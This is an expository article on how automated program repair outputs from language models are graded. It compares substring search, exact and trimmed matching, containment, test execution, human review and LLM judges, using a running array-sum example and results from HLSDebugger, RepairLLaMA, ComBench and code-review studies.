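# Strict and lenient grading of code fixes written by language models

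## How a code fix from a language model is graded

Automated program repair is the part of software engineering that tries to fix bugs without a programmer's help. Older tools searched through small edits, solved logical constraints or filled in hand-written templates. Using a large language model is simpler, since researchers show it a faulty program and ask for a corrected one. The model returns text, usually code mixed with explanation, and researchers have to decide whether it counts as a fix. They may search the answer for a stored correct piece of code (the reference snippet), measure how much the answer resembles it, run tests, or ask a person or another model. These methods often disagree about the same answer.

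### What the model receives and what it returns

In *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) define repair as taking a buggy program P that violates a specification S and finding a variant P′ that satisfies S and whose distance from P is at most some limit ε. If ε is zero, nothing may change and the task is only to check whether P satisfies S, while if ε is infinite, the task becomes writing a program from scratch. In practice S is usually a test suite, and since tests cover only a few of the possible inputs, a program can pass them all and still be wrong. The field therefore distinguishes a plausible patch, which passes the available tests, from a correct one, which also behaves like the developer's own fix.

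Studies differ in how much help they give the model. In *HLSDebugger*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on high-level synthesis (HLS), where engineers describe a circuit in C++ or a similar language and a tool turns the description into hardware. They gave the models only the buggy code, because reliable tests for such code take a lot of expert labour to write. GPT-4 corrected 10.5% of the bugs. When they also supplied the bug's location, it corrected 43.6%. In *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that 10 of 66 repair systems assume a known location, so the scores from those systems don't measure the ability to find the bug.

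Some systems also show the model the tests that the code fails. ChatRepair, one of the 66, sends the failure messages back to the model after each attempt, for about 22 rounds on average. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories, the system gets the text of a reported issue and may edit any part of the codebase.

The form of the answer also varies. *RepairLLaMA* (2023) compared three forms: the whole corrected function, only the replacement for the faulty chunk, and a diff (a list of lines to remove and add). A replacement chunk can't be graded unless its location is known, so the form of the output is tied to the location information in the input. On 488 single-function bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, a model that received no location and returned whole functions produced test-passing patches for 79. Another version of the same model,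 trained to replace a marked chunk, produced them for 195.

### Five answers to one bug

A small example makes the differences between graders easier to follow. This function should add up an array of length N:

```c
int sum(int a[], int N) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= N; i++)
        s += a[i];
    return s;
}
```

Array positions run from 0 to N − 1, so the loop reads one element too many. The reference snippet is the corrected line, `for (int i = 0; i < N; i++)`. Suppose the test suite has two arrays, {1, 2, 3} and {10, 20, 30, 40}, and there are five answers to grade.

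- Answer A is a paragraph about off-by-one errors with the reference line in the middle of it.
- Answer B changes the condition to `i <= N - 1`, which is equivalent here. (If N were an unsigned integer it would not be: for an empty array, N − 1 would wrap round to a huge number.)
- Answer C quotes the right line in its prose, but the code underneath still has `i <= N`.
- Answer D replaces the body with `return N == 3 ? 6 : 100;`, which is right for the two tested arrays and wrong for almost any other.
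- Answer E rewrites the whole function around `while (N > 0) s += a[--N];` and is correct.

So A, B and E are fixes, and C and D are not.

### From answer to score

Every experiment caps the length of the model's output, and the choice of cap can affect the grade. Mastora and Sullivan (2026), in *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair*, ask for the complete corrected file and scale the cap with the length of the source, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens (word fragments). An answer that hits the cap breaks off mid-file and will probably not compile, though a text search might still find the right line in it.

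Next the grader extracts the code from the surrounding prose and formatting marks. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) describes a typical case from code generation on LeetCode problems. The outputs often included commentary, so a script extracted the code block, and the researchers kept the raw response for later checking. Some answers yield no code at all. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark, treats those as empty completions. A model can therefore lose a point over formatting even when its reasoning was fine. The pipeline in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) logs which extraction method it used on each answer, so that analysts can later separate formatting failures from reasoning failures.

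SWE-bench requires the repair system, rather than the grader, to extract the patch from the model's output. According to its *Evaluation Guide*, each submission is a record with a field that contains only the patch.

Normalisation, which comes third, removes differences that should not matter before the grader compares two texts. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of compilation errors, strips white space and comments, but the exact match in *RepairLLaMA* includes spaces and formatting. How much this lowers the score depends on the model. Before any training on repair data, the model reproduced the developer's fix character for character on 52 of the 488 bugs, and a comparison of syntax trees, which ignores layout, raised the count to 70. After training, with the same input and output format, the counts were 83 and 86, presumably because the model had learned the layout of the projects it would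 be graded on.

The fourth step is the verdict, by comparison or by execution. Comparison needs only a reference, while execution needs tests that can tell a right version from a wrong one and a program that builds. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists the sequence as preparing the environment, applying the patch, running the tests, deciding, and reporting. The check that the tests can tell the difference has to come earlier. Mastora and Sullivan kept a task only if the original program passed its test and the buggy version failed, and they threw out 75 candidates whose test could not distinguish the two. The array example could easily have been among them, because C does not forbid reading past the end of an array, and if the next memory cell happens to hold zero, the buggy function returns the right sum.

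Grading can also use more categories than pass and fail. *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (2025) sorts patches into plausible, timed out, uncompilable, wrong and unknown, and counts only the plausible ones as successes. The unknown category includes empty patches.

Finally the grader averages over tasks. With one attempt per bug this is just the share of bugs whose patch passes, which *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) calls Plausible@1. With several attempts, researchers usually report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts on a bug passed, then

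pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take a bug that a model fixes once in five tries. It contributes 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 to pass@1 and a full 1 to pass@5. In Mastora and Sullivan's results GPT-4o has a pass@1 of 53.3% and a pass@5 of 70.4%, from the same set of answers.

The score also depends on which tasks are included in the total. SWE-bench counts resolved and unresolved tasks separately from those with an empty patch or an error, such as a patch that did not apply. Suppose a system resolves 90 of 300 tasks, fails the tests on 150, and has an empty patch or an error on the other 60. Its score is 30% of all tasks, or 37.5% of the 240 tasks that the harness graded.

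Because evaluations differ in so many settings, few published scores measure the same thing. Yang and colleagues compared all 2,145 pairs among their 66 systems. One hundred pairs shared a benchmark name, and only one of those also matched on benchmark variant, metric, number of attempts, base model, and assumptions about bug location and tests.

### Which answers each grader accepts

The table gives each family of graders' verdict on the five answers. The verdicts hold if normalisation removes only white space and the tests catch the original bug. For graders that need code, extraction must also work, meaning that the line in answer A goes back into the original function and the grader compares or runs the faulty function in answer C.

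| Way of grading | A: reference line inside prose | B: `i <= N - 1` | C: right line quoted, bug kept | D: right only on tested arrays | E: correct rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict substring match (reference snippet anywhere in the answer) | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Exact match (whole answer equals the reference) | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
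| Trimmed exact match (surrounding text cut away first) | accepts | rejects | depends on the cut | rejects | rejects |
| AST match (same syntax tree) | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Similarity score | high | high | high | low | low |
| Tests | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Expert readers | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| LLM judge (another model reads the answer) | probably accepts | probably accepts | uncertain | uncertain | probably accepts |

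The entries for the LLM judge are deliberately uncertain because an LLM judge can approve code that isn't valid. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), a large model graded Python solutions to programming problems by reading them, without running any code. For one tested model, the judge approved 60.56% of the answers that were not valid Python.

A grader can reject a correct fix (a false rejection), as a strict substring match does with `i <= N - 1`, or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance), as tests do when they pass the function that is right only for the two arrays they use. Exact match on the whole answer rejects all five, so it makes no false acceptances here but falsely rejects all three real fixes.

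Within ten attempts per bug, the best model in *RepairLLaMA* produced a patch that passed the tests for 195 of the 488 Defects4J bugs. Expert readers found a patch equivalent to the developer's for 144 bugs, and 124 had a patch identical to the developer's. The share of bugs counted as fixed therefore ranges from 25% under exact match to 40% under the tests. If the readers were right, passing the tests overcounts the fixed bugs by 51, and exact match undercounts them by 20. Readers can make mistakes, though, and the developer's fix is only one standard of correctness.

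### Strict about what?

"Strict" and "lenient" cover three separate choices, and a grader can be strict on one and lenient on another, so the graders can't be ranked from strict to lenient.

One grading choice is where in the answer the fix may appear. Exact match requires the answer to be the fix and nothing else, while substring match accepts the fix anywhere, including in prose. Substring match therefore accepts answer A, which has the reference line inside a paragraph. It also accepts answer C, whose prose is right but whose code is wrong, unless the grader distinguishes between prose and code.

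Graders also differ in how closely a fix must resemble the reference, which determines whether `i <= N - 1` and the rewritten function pass. Some require identical characters, some require only identical syntax trees, and some require no resemblance. The names of these requirements can be misleading. For example, *ComBench* reports an "exact match" when the developer's repair contains the model's patch, so a patch that makes only some of the developer's changes can qualify, provided the program compiles.

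The remaining choice is what behaviour the fix must show. Text comparison doesn't test behaviour at all. Among graders that run the code, *Beyond Pass Rate* gives partial credit for the share of test cases passed, while many others require the fix to pass them all. Some studies also have people review the fixes. In *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026), two authors inspected every plausible patch, and a patch did not count as correct if they still disagreed after discussion. Only this kind of review rejects answer D for the right reason. Text comparison also rejects D, but it rejects the correct rewrite too.

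Graders can be strict in some ways and lenient in others. Wang and colleagues used a strict substring match, which requires the text of the expected fix but accepts it anywhere in the output, and doesn't test what the code does. *EpiCaR* (2026), a study that includes Python code generation, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its extractor searches for code by keyword if it finds no marked block, and adds the function header if the model left it out. To meet the paper's "Strict Pass Criterion", the program must then run without errors and satisfy every assertion.

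A fix can also be judged by how far it departs from the buggy program, which the formal definition limits with ε. Most test-based graders drop that limit, so a complete rewrite scores the same as a one-character repair. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) accounts for the size of the change by measuring edit precision, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. On programs with injected single-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76.1% of the time with a precision of 39.7%, although the prompt had asked for minimal edits. Qwen3-Coder-480B passed 70.3% of the time with a precision of 65.8%. A team that has to review every changed line might well prefer Qwen3-Coder-480B despite its lower test score.

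## Searching the answer for the reference snippet

The simplest way to grade an answer that mixes code and prose is to search it for the reference snippet. A search needs no compiler, tests or expert reader, so it is most attractive in fields where checking code takes a lot of work, such as hardware design. *Software/Hardware Co-design for LLM and Its Application for Design Verification* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers verify a circuit. They write test inputs and a test bench by hand, set limits on which inputs are legal, read coverage reports, adjust the parameters and start again. Verification can take 45% to 55% of the design cycle.

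In July 2025, Wang and colleagues released HLSDebugger, a model that repairs logic bugs in HLS code. A program with a logic bug usually compiles but does the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues had no tests, so they graded corrections with what they call a "strict substring match".

### The rule in HLSDebugger

They use this rule because language models answer in a flexible format, mixing descriptions into the code, and a metric that is too strict may underestimate them. Requiring the whole answer to match the reference exactly would reject any answer that opens with "Here is the corrected line".

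The rule has three steps. The grader limits the model's output to three times the length of the reference snippet, removes spaces and "special characters", and accepts the answer if the snippet appears unbroken in what is left. In Python it would look roughly like this:

```python
def accepts(answer, reference, strip):
    window = answer[:3 * len(reference)]
    return strip(reference) in strip(window)
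```

The sketch fills in two details. Wang and colleagues mention stripping only the model's output, but the reference must go through the same function, because a reference like `int m=0;` contains a space and could never match text without spaces. They also don't give the unit of length. The sketch counts characters, though a limit on generation would more naturally count tokens. They don't say which characters are "special" either, and that choice affects the verdicts a good deal.

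The metric only checks whether the model wrote the same text that was in the program before the bug, although Wang and colleagues introduce it as a way to check whether the generated snippets have the desired functionality.

### Where the bugs and references come from

The test programs come from Chrysalis, a dataset that Wan and colleagues built from 11 open-source collections of HLS code. They extracted more than 1,000 functions and had GPT-4 insert one or two types of bug into each. The nine bug types allow 9 single bugs and 36 pairs, so a function can have up to 45 faulty versions. Wan and colleagues validated the bugs by comparing the altered code with the original, but they don't describe running either version, so some inserted "bugs" may not change what the function does. Mastora and Sullivan's benchmark avoids this problem because it includes only tasks where a test could distinguish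 the two versions.

Wang and colleagues drew about 2,000 samples at random and report that average accuracy barely changed after the first 500. Their list has eight types of bug:

- reading outside an array
- using an uninitialised variable
- shifting by too many bits
- an infinite loop
- unintended sign extension
- a mistake in unrolling a loop by hand
- starting a variable at zero when it needs another value
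- copying from the wrong half of a split buffer

The ninth type in Chrysalis is a mix-up between `*p++` and `(*p)++`, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why it is missing. They define the task as replacing one buggy snippet with one correct snippet, but don't explain how they graded programs with two bugs.

The training data is separate from the test data. GPT-3.5, rather than GPT-4, inserted the bugs for about 300,000 training samples, using code from GitHub and code converted from a lower-level hardware language. Wang and colleagues removed about 2,000 samples that closely resembled the test programs. Removing them reduces the risk that the model memorised the test functions, but the model could still learn how HLS programmers usually write a line and how much code a typical reference snippet covers.

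HLSDebugger has two parts. An encoder reads the program and marks the tokens that look buggy, and a decoder writes the correction. Training the decoder means minimising

L = − Σₖ log p(cₖ | c₁, …, cₖ₋₁, encoder output),

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the tokens of the reference snippet. The sum gets smaller as the model gives the reference text a higher probability. So HLSDebugger practised, on other programs, producing exactly the kind of string that the grader looks for, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. The decoder also outputs a bare snippet, so it has little to fear from the length cap.

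### Scores with and without the bug's location

Wang and colleagues ran the correction task first without and then with the bug's true location.

| Model | Location not given | Location given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.5% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-7B, fine-tuned on HLS code without bug labels | 6.3% | 14.7% |
| Gemma-7B, fine-tuned on labelled bugs and fixes | 15.1% | 45.4% |
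| HLSDebugger | 37.6% | 49.1% |

HLSDebugger's lead over GPT-4 falls from 27.1 points to 5.5 when both models are given the bug's location, probably because HLSDebugger is much better at finding bugs but only slightly better at fixing them. It ranked the buggy line first in 79.5% of programs, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4. Multiplying these rates by each model's score with the location given predicts scores without it of 39.0% for HLSDebugger and 8.6% for GPT-4, close to the actual 37.6% and 10.5%.

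The same calculation overestimates the score of another system in the study. Wang and colleagues also trained the encoder alone and had GPT-4 write the corrections from its output. That encoder ranked the right line first in 76.7% of programs, so by this calculation the combination should have scored about 33%, but it scored 18.9%.

One possible explanation is that the true location can mark the exact text that the reference snippet replaces, which indicates how much code GPT-4 should rewrite and return. The encoder's marks are less precise, and only 46.1% of the tokens it flags are part of the bug. A model with a rough location might diagnose the bug correctly but fail the search because it returns too much or too little code. If so, the true location helps a model match the dataset's format as well as repair the program, and the shrinking gap doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

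Comparing the two Gemma models raises the same difficulty. Both have 7 billion parameters and were trained on HLS code, but only one was also trained on labelled fixes. When given the bug's location, that model scores 45.4%, about 31 points above the other and slightly above GPT-4. Some of the gain surely comes from better repair skill, but some may come from learning to answer with a bare snippet in the dataset's style. The Java results in *RepairLLaMA* suggest a similar effect on code layout. Ignoring spaces when matching removes most layout differences, but not differences in variable names or between equivalent expressions.

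Since Wang and colleagues didn't regrade the same answers with a second metric, the size of the error is unknown. It is still possible to ask how large it would have to be to change the result. If the second run also used 2,000 programs, the grader rejected 1,128 of GPT-4's answers and 1,018 of HLSDebugger's. Suppose that 20% of GPT-4's rejected answers were really correct, and 10% of HLSDebugger's. The true scores would then be 54.9% for GPT-4 and 54.2% for HLSDebugger, and the order would flip. (Chance variation in a sample of that size is about 3 points either way, so a lead of 5.5 points is probably not luck. The worry is the metric.)

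The grading method is much less likely to explain HLSDebugger's lead in the first run. For the two models to be equal, about 30% of GPT-4's rejected answers would have to be correct, and none of HLSDebugger's. That is hard to believe, because GPT-4 ranked the wrong line first in four programs out of five. HLSDebugger is therefore very likely the better system when nobody supplies the location, although the "more than three times better" figure compares only string matches.

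### Correct fixes that the search rejects

In the array example, the search rejects two correct fixes, answer B (`i <= N - 1`) and answer E (the `while` loop), because neither contains the reference line.

The same can happen with the example that Wang and colleagues use to illustrate the task. Their function, `Count10`, adds its argument `n` to a variable `m` ten times and returns the total. The bug is that `int m;` declares `m` without giving it a starting value.

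The reference is `int m=0;`. A model could leave `int m;` alone and add `m = 0;` on the next line, or it could replace the whole body with `return 10 * n;`. The search would reject both answers, although either would fix the bug.

A grader could store several references and accept any of them, but the number of references grows quickly. The loop condition can be `i < N`, `N > i` or `i <= N - 1`, and the increment can be `i++`, `++i` or `i += 1`. That makes nine versions of one line even without renaming `i`, and none of them helps with answer E. A program could instead rewrite both texts into a standard form before comparing them, but this requires code that parses, and an answer full of prose doesn't. Running tests avoids the problem, but someone has to write them, and Wang and colleagues chose a text search to avoid that work.

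The length cap causes a different kind of false rejection. If the reference has length L, the grader reads 3L of the answer, and the reference itself takes up L of that. A model can therefore write at most 2L of other text before the fix. For the array loop, which is 27 characters long, that leaves 54 characters. Suppose answer A begins like this:

> The loop condition uses <=, so the final pass reads a[N], which lies outside the array.

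That sentence has 87 characters and the grader checks only the first 81, so it never reaches the corrected line. The search accepts answer A without the cap, but the cap makes this version of it fail, even though the metric is supposed to accommodate this sort of mixed answer.

The cap leaves the least room for answers when the fix is short. Wang and colleagues show how an ordinary language model might answer the `Count10` question. It first quotes the wrong part, `int m;`, and then gives the right snippet, `int m=0;`. The reference has 8 characters, so a literal cap would cut the answer off after 24 characters, in the middle of the opening sentence. A cap counted in tokens would also cut off the correct snippet, since the limit would be about 15 tokens and the snippet starts after roughly 18. The answer is only an illustration, and Wang and colleagues may have applied the cap differently,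 for example by starting the count after the explanation. If they did apply it literally, it would have hurt GPT-4 far more than HLSDebugger.

A higher cap would fix this, but it would also give a model more chances to match the reference. A model could list five candidate lines for the loop condition, and the search would accept the answer if any of them was right, so five attempts would be scored as one. Graders could instead keep the tight cap and ask for code only. A model that fixes the bug but adds an explanation anyway would then lose the point, so the score would partly measure how well models follow formatting instructions.

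### Wrong answers that contain the snippet

The search accepts answer C, which has correct prose but faulty code, as long as the quoted line falls within the cap. It would also accept an answer that quoted the correct line and advised against it. Searching only the code part of the answer prevents both mistakes, but the grader then has to find that part, and it will wrongly reject some answers that give a correct line without marking it as code.

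A short reference can also match inside wrong code. Suppose the dataset stores only the changed condition, `i < N`. An answer with `i < N + 1` contains that text and passes, although for whole numbers it means the same as `i <= N`, the original bug. Requiring the match to end at a word boundary would not help, since `N` is a complete word in `i < N + 1`. Storing the whole line solves this case, because `i < N;` doesn't occur in `i < N + 1;`. But a correct answer can differ from a longer reference in more ways, so the grader will reject more equivalent fixes.

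The reference may already appear in the buggy program. For example, a function might have two loops over the same array, one with a correct header and one with a faulty header. A model that returns the function unchanged then passes, because the search finds the header of the loop that was already correct. The tight length cap gives some protection, since a long function won't fit. A grader could also count how often the reference occurs in the original program and require one more occurrence in the answer. This works if the model returns the whole program, but if it returns only the corrected line, the reference occurs just once and the grader would reject a correct fix.

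#### What stripping does to the text

The most serious failure depends on what Wang and colleagues mean by "special characters". They may mean line breaks and the marks that format a code block, which would be harmless. They may also mean everything except letters and digits. For the array example, the two readings give:

| Code | Only spaces removed | Spaces and all punctuation removed |
|---|---|---|
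| Reference: `for (int i = 0; i < N; i++)` | `for(inti=0;i<N;i++)` | `forinti0iNi` |
| Original bug: `for (int i = 0; i <= N; i++)` | `for(inti=0;i<=N;i++)` | `forinti0iNi` |
| Answer B: `for (int i = 0; i <= N - 1; i++)` | `for(inti=0;i<=N-1;i++)` | `forinti0iN1i` |

Without punctuation, the reference and the faulty line are the same string. The grader would accept an answer that copied the faulty line unchanged and reject answer B, which fixes it. Likewise, the `*p++` and `(*p)++` in the ninth Chrysalis type would both become `p`.

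The search can accept buggy code even when the stripped strings differ. For example, the correct line might be `memcpy(dst, buf, n)` and the buggy one `memcpy(dst, buf + n, n)`, which copies from the wrong half of the buffer. Without punctuation and spaces, they become `memcpydstbufn` and `memcpydstbufnn`. The second contains the first, so the search accepts the buggy line as a fix. Similarly, `int m = 1;` becomes `intm1`, which the search also finds in `int m = 10;` after stripping.

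Prose can also produce a match by accident. If the reference is `i < N`, stripping leaves `iN`. An explanation that ends one sentence with "the last value of i" and starts the next with "Now" contains `iN` once stripping removes the full stop and the space.

If "special characters" is read broadly, stripping them would inflate scores on bugs that change comparisons or operators, but not on some other types. One inserted bug that Wang and colleagues give as an example changes `m<<16` to `m<<32`, and the digits survive stripping. Another replaces `int m = s.y;` with `int m;`, and those also remain different. The grader accepted 10.5% of GPT-4's answers in the first run, so false acceptances could have inflated that score by at most 10.5 percentage points. The limit for HLSDebugger is 37.6 points, which is much less reassuring.

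A simple fix is available. The grader should remove white space and formatting marks but keep the characters that belong to the programming language. It would then occasionally reject a correct answer over a missing semicolon. A more careful grader would split both texts into the language's tokens and compare those, which would also distinguish `1` from `10`. This is awkward when an answer mixes code and English, because apostrophes are common in English prose but open a character constant in C.

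#### Fixes that only delete code

If the array function had a stray `N++;` before the loop, the correct fix would be to delete it. The fix adds no code, so the reference snippet would be empty. Python, like most languages, treats the empty string as a substring of every string, so the grader would accept any answer. If the programmer added a special case for empty snippets, the grader would have to either reject every answer or drop the task.

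Empty references should be rare in HLSDebugger's data, where each bug replaces one piece of code with another. They would be a bigger problem with real bug fixes, some of which only delete code. One remedy is to add the neighbouring lines to the reference, so that an answer passes only if it contains the line before the deletion followed directly by the line after it. A model that just writes "delete `N++;`" would then fail, although the advice is right. The grader could instead check that the deleted code is absent from the answer, but the same answer would fail that check too, because it contains `N++;`.

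### Turning the search around

*ComBench*, the benchmark of compilation errors, reverses the strict substring match, which checks whether the answer contains the reference. Its "exact match" checks whether the developer's change contains the model's, and also requires the patch to compile.

The reversed rule suits the benchmark's references, which come from real commits to four large C and C++ projects. Developers often fix a compilation error in the same commit as something unrelated. The researchers remove files unrelated to the error, but unrelated edits stay in the remaining files. A strict substring match would require the model to reproduce all of those edits, whereas under the reversed rule it can pass with only the edits that the error needs. Prose in the answer is less of an issue, because the grader works on changes to the code. In the simpler of the benchmark's two settings, the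 model has to answer with search-and-replace edits.

A strict substring match therefore allows any amount of extra text but no omissions, while containment allows omissions but no extra changes. Only a patch identical to the developer's would satisfy both.

The requirement to compile matters because every reference contains the empty patch, so containment alone would accept a model that did nothing. In *ComBench*, the empty patch fails because the original program doesn't compile. The requirement wouldn't catch an empty patch for logic bugs like those in HLSDebugger, where the faulty program already compiles.

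*ComBench* also reports how many patches its human readers judged semantically correct, so it is possible to see how often the containment rule goes wrong. These are the totals for three models on all 200 errors, when the models received the relevant files and the error's location:

| Model | Compiles | Semantically correct | Contained in the developer's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 146 | 82 | 40 |
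| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 116 | 73 | 48 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 114 | 68 | 41 |

The containment rule rejected at least 42 of GPT-5's 82 correct patches and at least 25 of Gemini's 73. Of the three models, GPT-5 has the most correct patches and the fewest that pass the rule. It may write fixes that look less like the developers', but a single extra line, even a sensible one, is enough to make a patch fail.

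False acceptances seem to be much rarer, but the results contain at least one. Among the 19 errors from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Qwen3-32B working as an agent produced five patches that pass the containment rule, but the readers judged only four of its patches correct. Barring a clerical error, at least one patch made some of the developer's changes, compiled, and was still wrong. For example, a developer might correct the type of a variable, which the compiler requires, and also enlarge a buffer to suit the new type, which the compiler doesn't check. A patch with only the first change would compile and pass the rule but leave the buffer too small.

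Requiring the model to make all the developer's changes would catch such a patch. But it would also require the unrelated edits that the containment rule could ignore, unless someone removed them from the 200 references by hand.

### Searching the program's output

A substring search is much safer when it searches a program's output. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) presents nearly 100 tests taken from Carlini's past conversations with language models. They include converting a Python function to faster C, explaining compressed JavaScript and writing one-line shell commands. Each test is a chain of small steps, and many chains end in a substring evaluator.

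The podcast Latent Space describes a simple test that prompts a model to write "hello world" in Python, runs the resulting program, and searches its output for "hello world". The test never compares the code with a reference, so a program with a loop, a function or an odd variable name passes as long as it prints the right words. An explanation that merely quotes the words doesn't count, because the test searches only the program's output.

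The benchmark also has a debugging test that doesn't run any code. The model has to explain why some Python code fails to match two strings, and the cause is a stray curly brace in the input. A second model compares the explanation with the known cause and must reply either "The student passes" or "The student fails". The substring evaluator then looks for "student passes". The search only has to distinguish two verdicts, which it can do even when the second model adds a paragraph of reasoning around the verdict. It would wrongly record a pass if that model wrote "I can't say that the student passes". Otherwise, the quality of the grade depends on the second model.

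Both tests work because the expected text is short and can be written in few ways. A line of code allows more variation, as the nine versions of the loop header show. But short strings can cause false matches because they turn up inside longer ones. Suppose a grader runs the array function on {1, 2, 3} and searches the output for "6". The buggy version reads one element too many, so if the next memory cell holds 10, it prints 16, and the search matches the 6 in 16. Comparing the whole output with "6" would catch the bug, but it would also reject a correct program that printed "Sum: 6".

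## Trimming extra text before an exact comparison

A strict substring match allows extra text around the fix, but exact match doesn't. Under exact match, a model that writes the corrected loop header and then starts a second function scores zero, the same as a model that left the bug in.

Exact match works well for models that return only code. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) introduced CodeReviewer, a model for code refinement, the task of revising a piece of code to address a reviewer's comment. Some revisions fix bugs, while others rename a variable or reword a comment. CodeReviewer reproduced the developer's revision exactly in more than 30% of cases. Returning the code unchanged scored 0.00 on exact match, but 58.75 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences.

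Chat models add explanations, and models that complete code in an editor often overgenerate, meaning they keep writing after the required answer is complete. This extra text makes an exact comparison fail, so several research groups trim the output first.

### Cutting at the reference's first and last lines

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT in Automated Code Refinement*, proposed a rule called EM-trim. If the reference's first line occurs in the answer, the grader deletes everything before it. If the reference's last line occurs, the grader deletes everything after it. What remains must equal the reference exactly. BLEU-trim makes the same cuts and then computes BLEU. In Python, EM-trim might look like this:

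```python
def em_trim(answer, reference):
    lines = reference.splitlines()
    first, last = lines[0], lines[-1]
    if first in answer:
        answer = answer[answer.find(first):]
    if last in answer:
        answer = answer[:answer.rfind(last) + len(last)]
    return answer == reference
```

This version starts at the first copy of the opening line and ends at the last copy of the closing line. Guo and colleagues don't say which copy to use when a line occurs more than once, and that matters whenever a model quotes the old code. Suppose the reference is the whole corrected array function, and a model answers:

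```
Your function reads one element too many:

int sum(int a[], int N) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= N; i++)
        s += a[i];
    return s;
}

This version stops in time:

int sum(int a[], int N) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < N; i++)
        s += a[i];
    return s;
}
```

The bug is in the third line of the function, so the old and new versions have the same first line. The grader keeps everything from the first copy of that line to the final brace. This includes the old function and the sentence between the two versions, so the grader rejects a correct answer. Starting at the last copy of the header would fix this, but the grader would then reject an answer that gives the new function first and repeats the old one for comparison.

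Any answer that passes EM-trim must contain the reference unbroken, so it would also pass a strict substring match with no length cap. An answer that passes the substring match fails EM-trim only when the reference's first or last line also appears elsewhere in the answer. For a one-line reference, the two rules are nearly the same, and EM-trim also wrongly accepts answer C, which quotes the correct loop header in prose above code that still has the bug. If the reference were the whole function, EM-trim would compare it with the faulty function in answer C and reject the answer.

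### Code review scores before and after trimming

Guo and colleagues compared CodeReviewer with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo, used in March 2023) on 13,104 test samples from the original CodeReview dataset and 14,568 from a newer one. The newer dataset was filtered more strictly for quality and contains only reviews from 2022 onwards, after ChatGPT's training data ended.

Caumartin, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of Llama Models in Automated Code Refinement*, repeated the experiment with small open models and reused the trimming code. They used smaller samples of 984 tasks from the original dataset and 1,122 from the newer one. The table gives the percentage of answers that match.

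| Model | Original set, exact match | Original set, EM-trim | Newer set, exact match | Newer set, EM-trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer | 32.49 | 32.55 | 14.84 | 15.50 |
| ChatGPT | 16.70 | 19.47 | 19.52 | 22.78 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 8.94 | 11.89 | 8.38 | 13.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.84 | 9.76 | 9.45 | 11.59 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.76 | 4.98 | 4.01 | 8.56 |

On the original set, trimming adds about 363 exact matches for ChatGPT and about 8 for CodeReviewer, which reduces CodeReviewer's lead from 15.8 points to 13.1. On the newer set, ChatGPT leads under both metrics, and trimming widens its lead from 4.7 points to 7.3. Trimming favours the chat model, as expected, but the choice of test set affects this comparison far more.

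Trimming is more likely to change the ranking of models with similar scores. On the newer set, Llama 3.1 leads CodeLlama by roughly 12 answers under exact match but trails it by roughly 24 after trimming. Either gap could be luck. Still, trimming turned about 60 of CodeLlama's answers into matches and only 24 of Llama 3.1's. Caumartin and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.1 often put the name of the programming language inside the code block even though they had told it not to. That can't explain why it falls behind after trimming, because EM-trim deletes anything above the first line of the code.

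Trimming also changes which model scores higher on BLEU. On the original set, ChatGPT leads CodeLlama by 68.26 to 64.01, but after trimming, CodeLlama leads by 77.75 to 75.12. Caumartin and colleagues use the trimmed scores to conclude that CodeLlama performs comparably to ChatGPT. ChatGPT is well ahead on exact match, with or without trimming.

EM-trim still rejects many correct revisions. Guo and colleagues examined 206 answers that failed it even though the reviewer's comment fully described the developer's change, and judged 42 of them correct. (They give the number as 51 in one place, but their breakdown and percentage both match 42.) Of these, 19 differed only in code style, 8 were reasonable improvements on the original, and 2 corrected grammar that the developer had left alone. In the other 13, ChatGPT returned the changed code without the unchanged code around it, which trimming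 can't fix because it only removes text.

The 206 failures came from 285 sampled tasks with such comments, so ChatGPT had passed the other 79, or 27.7% of the sample. Adding the 42 would raise its score to 42.5%, a much bigger change than trimming made on either full test set.

Caumartin and colleagues found something similar in 39 tasks where either ChatGPT or CodeLlama matched the developer's solution and the other model offered a different one. The different solution was valid in 18 of these tasks. CodeLlama wrote 14 of the valid solutions and ChatGPT wrote 4, so EM-trim undercounted CodeLlama's valid solutions more than ChatGPT's in this sample.

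### Keeping only the start of the output

Code completion needs different trimming because the model should begin with the answer, and any extra text usually follows it. In *Code2LoRA*, Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete assertions, the lines in a test that state what value the code should produce. The expected text has a median length of three tokens. Their grader removes control markers and trailing comments and keeps the first line of the output. It may then cut further, at the first comma or after the first token. After light normalisation, the result must equal the reference.

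A grader that always cut at the first comma would reject a correct list such as `[1, 2]`, and about a tenth of the expected values are collections. The grader used by Hotsko and colleagues probably takes the form of the expected value into account, though they don't say so explicitly.

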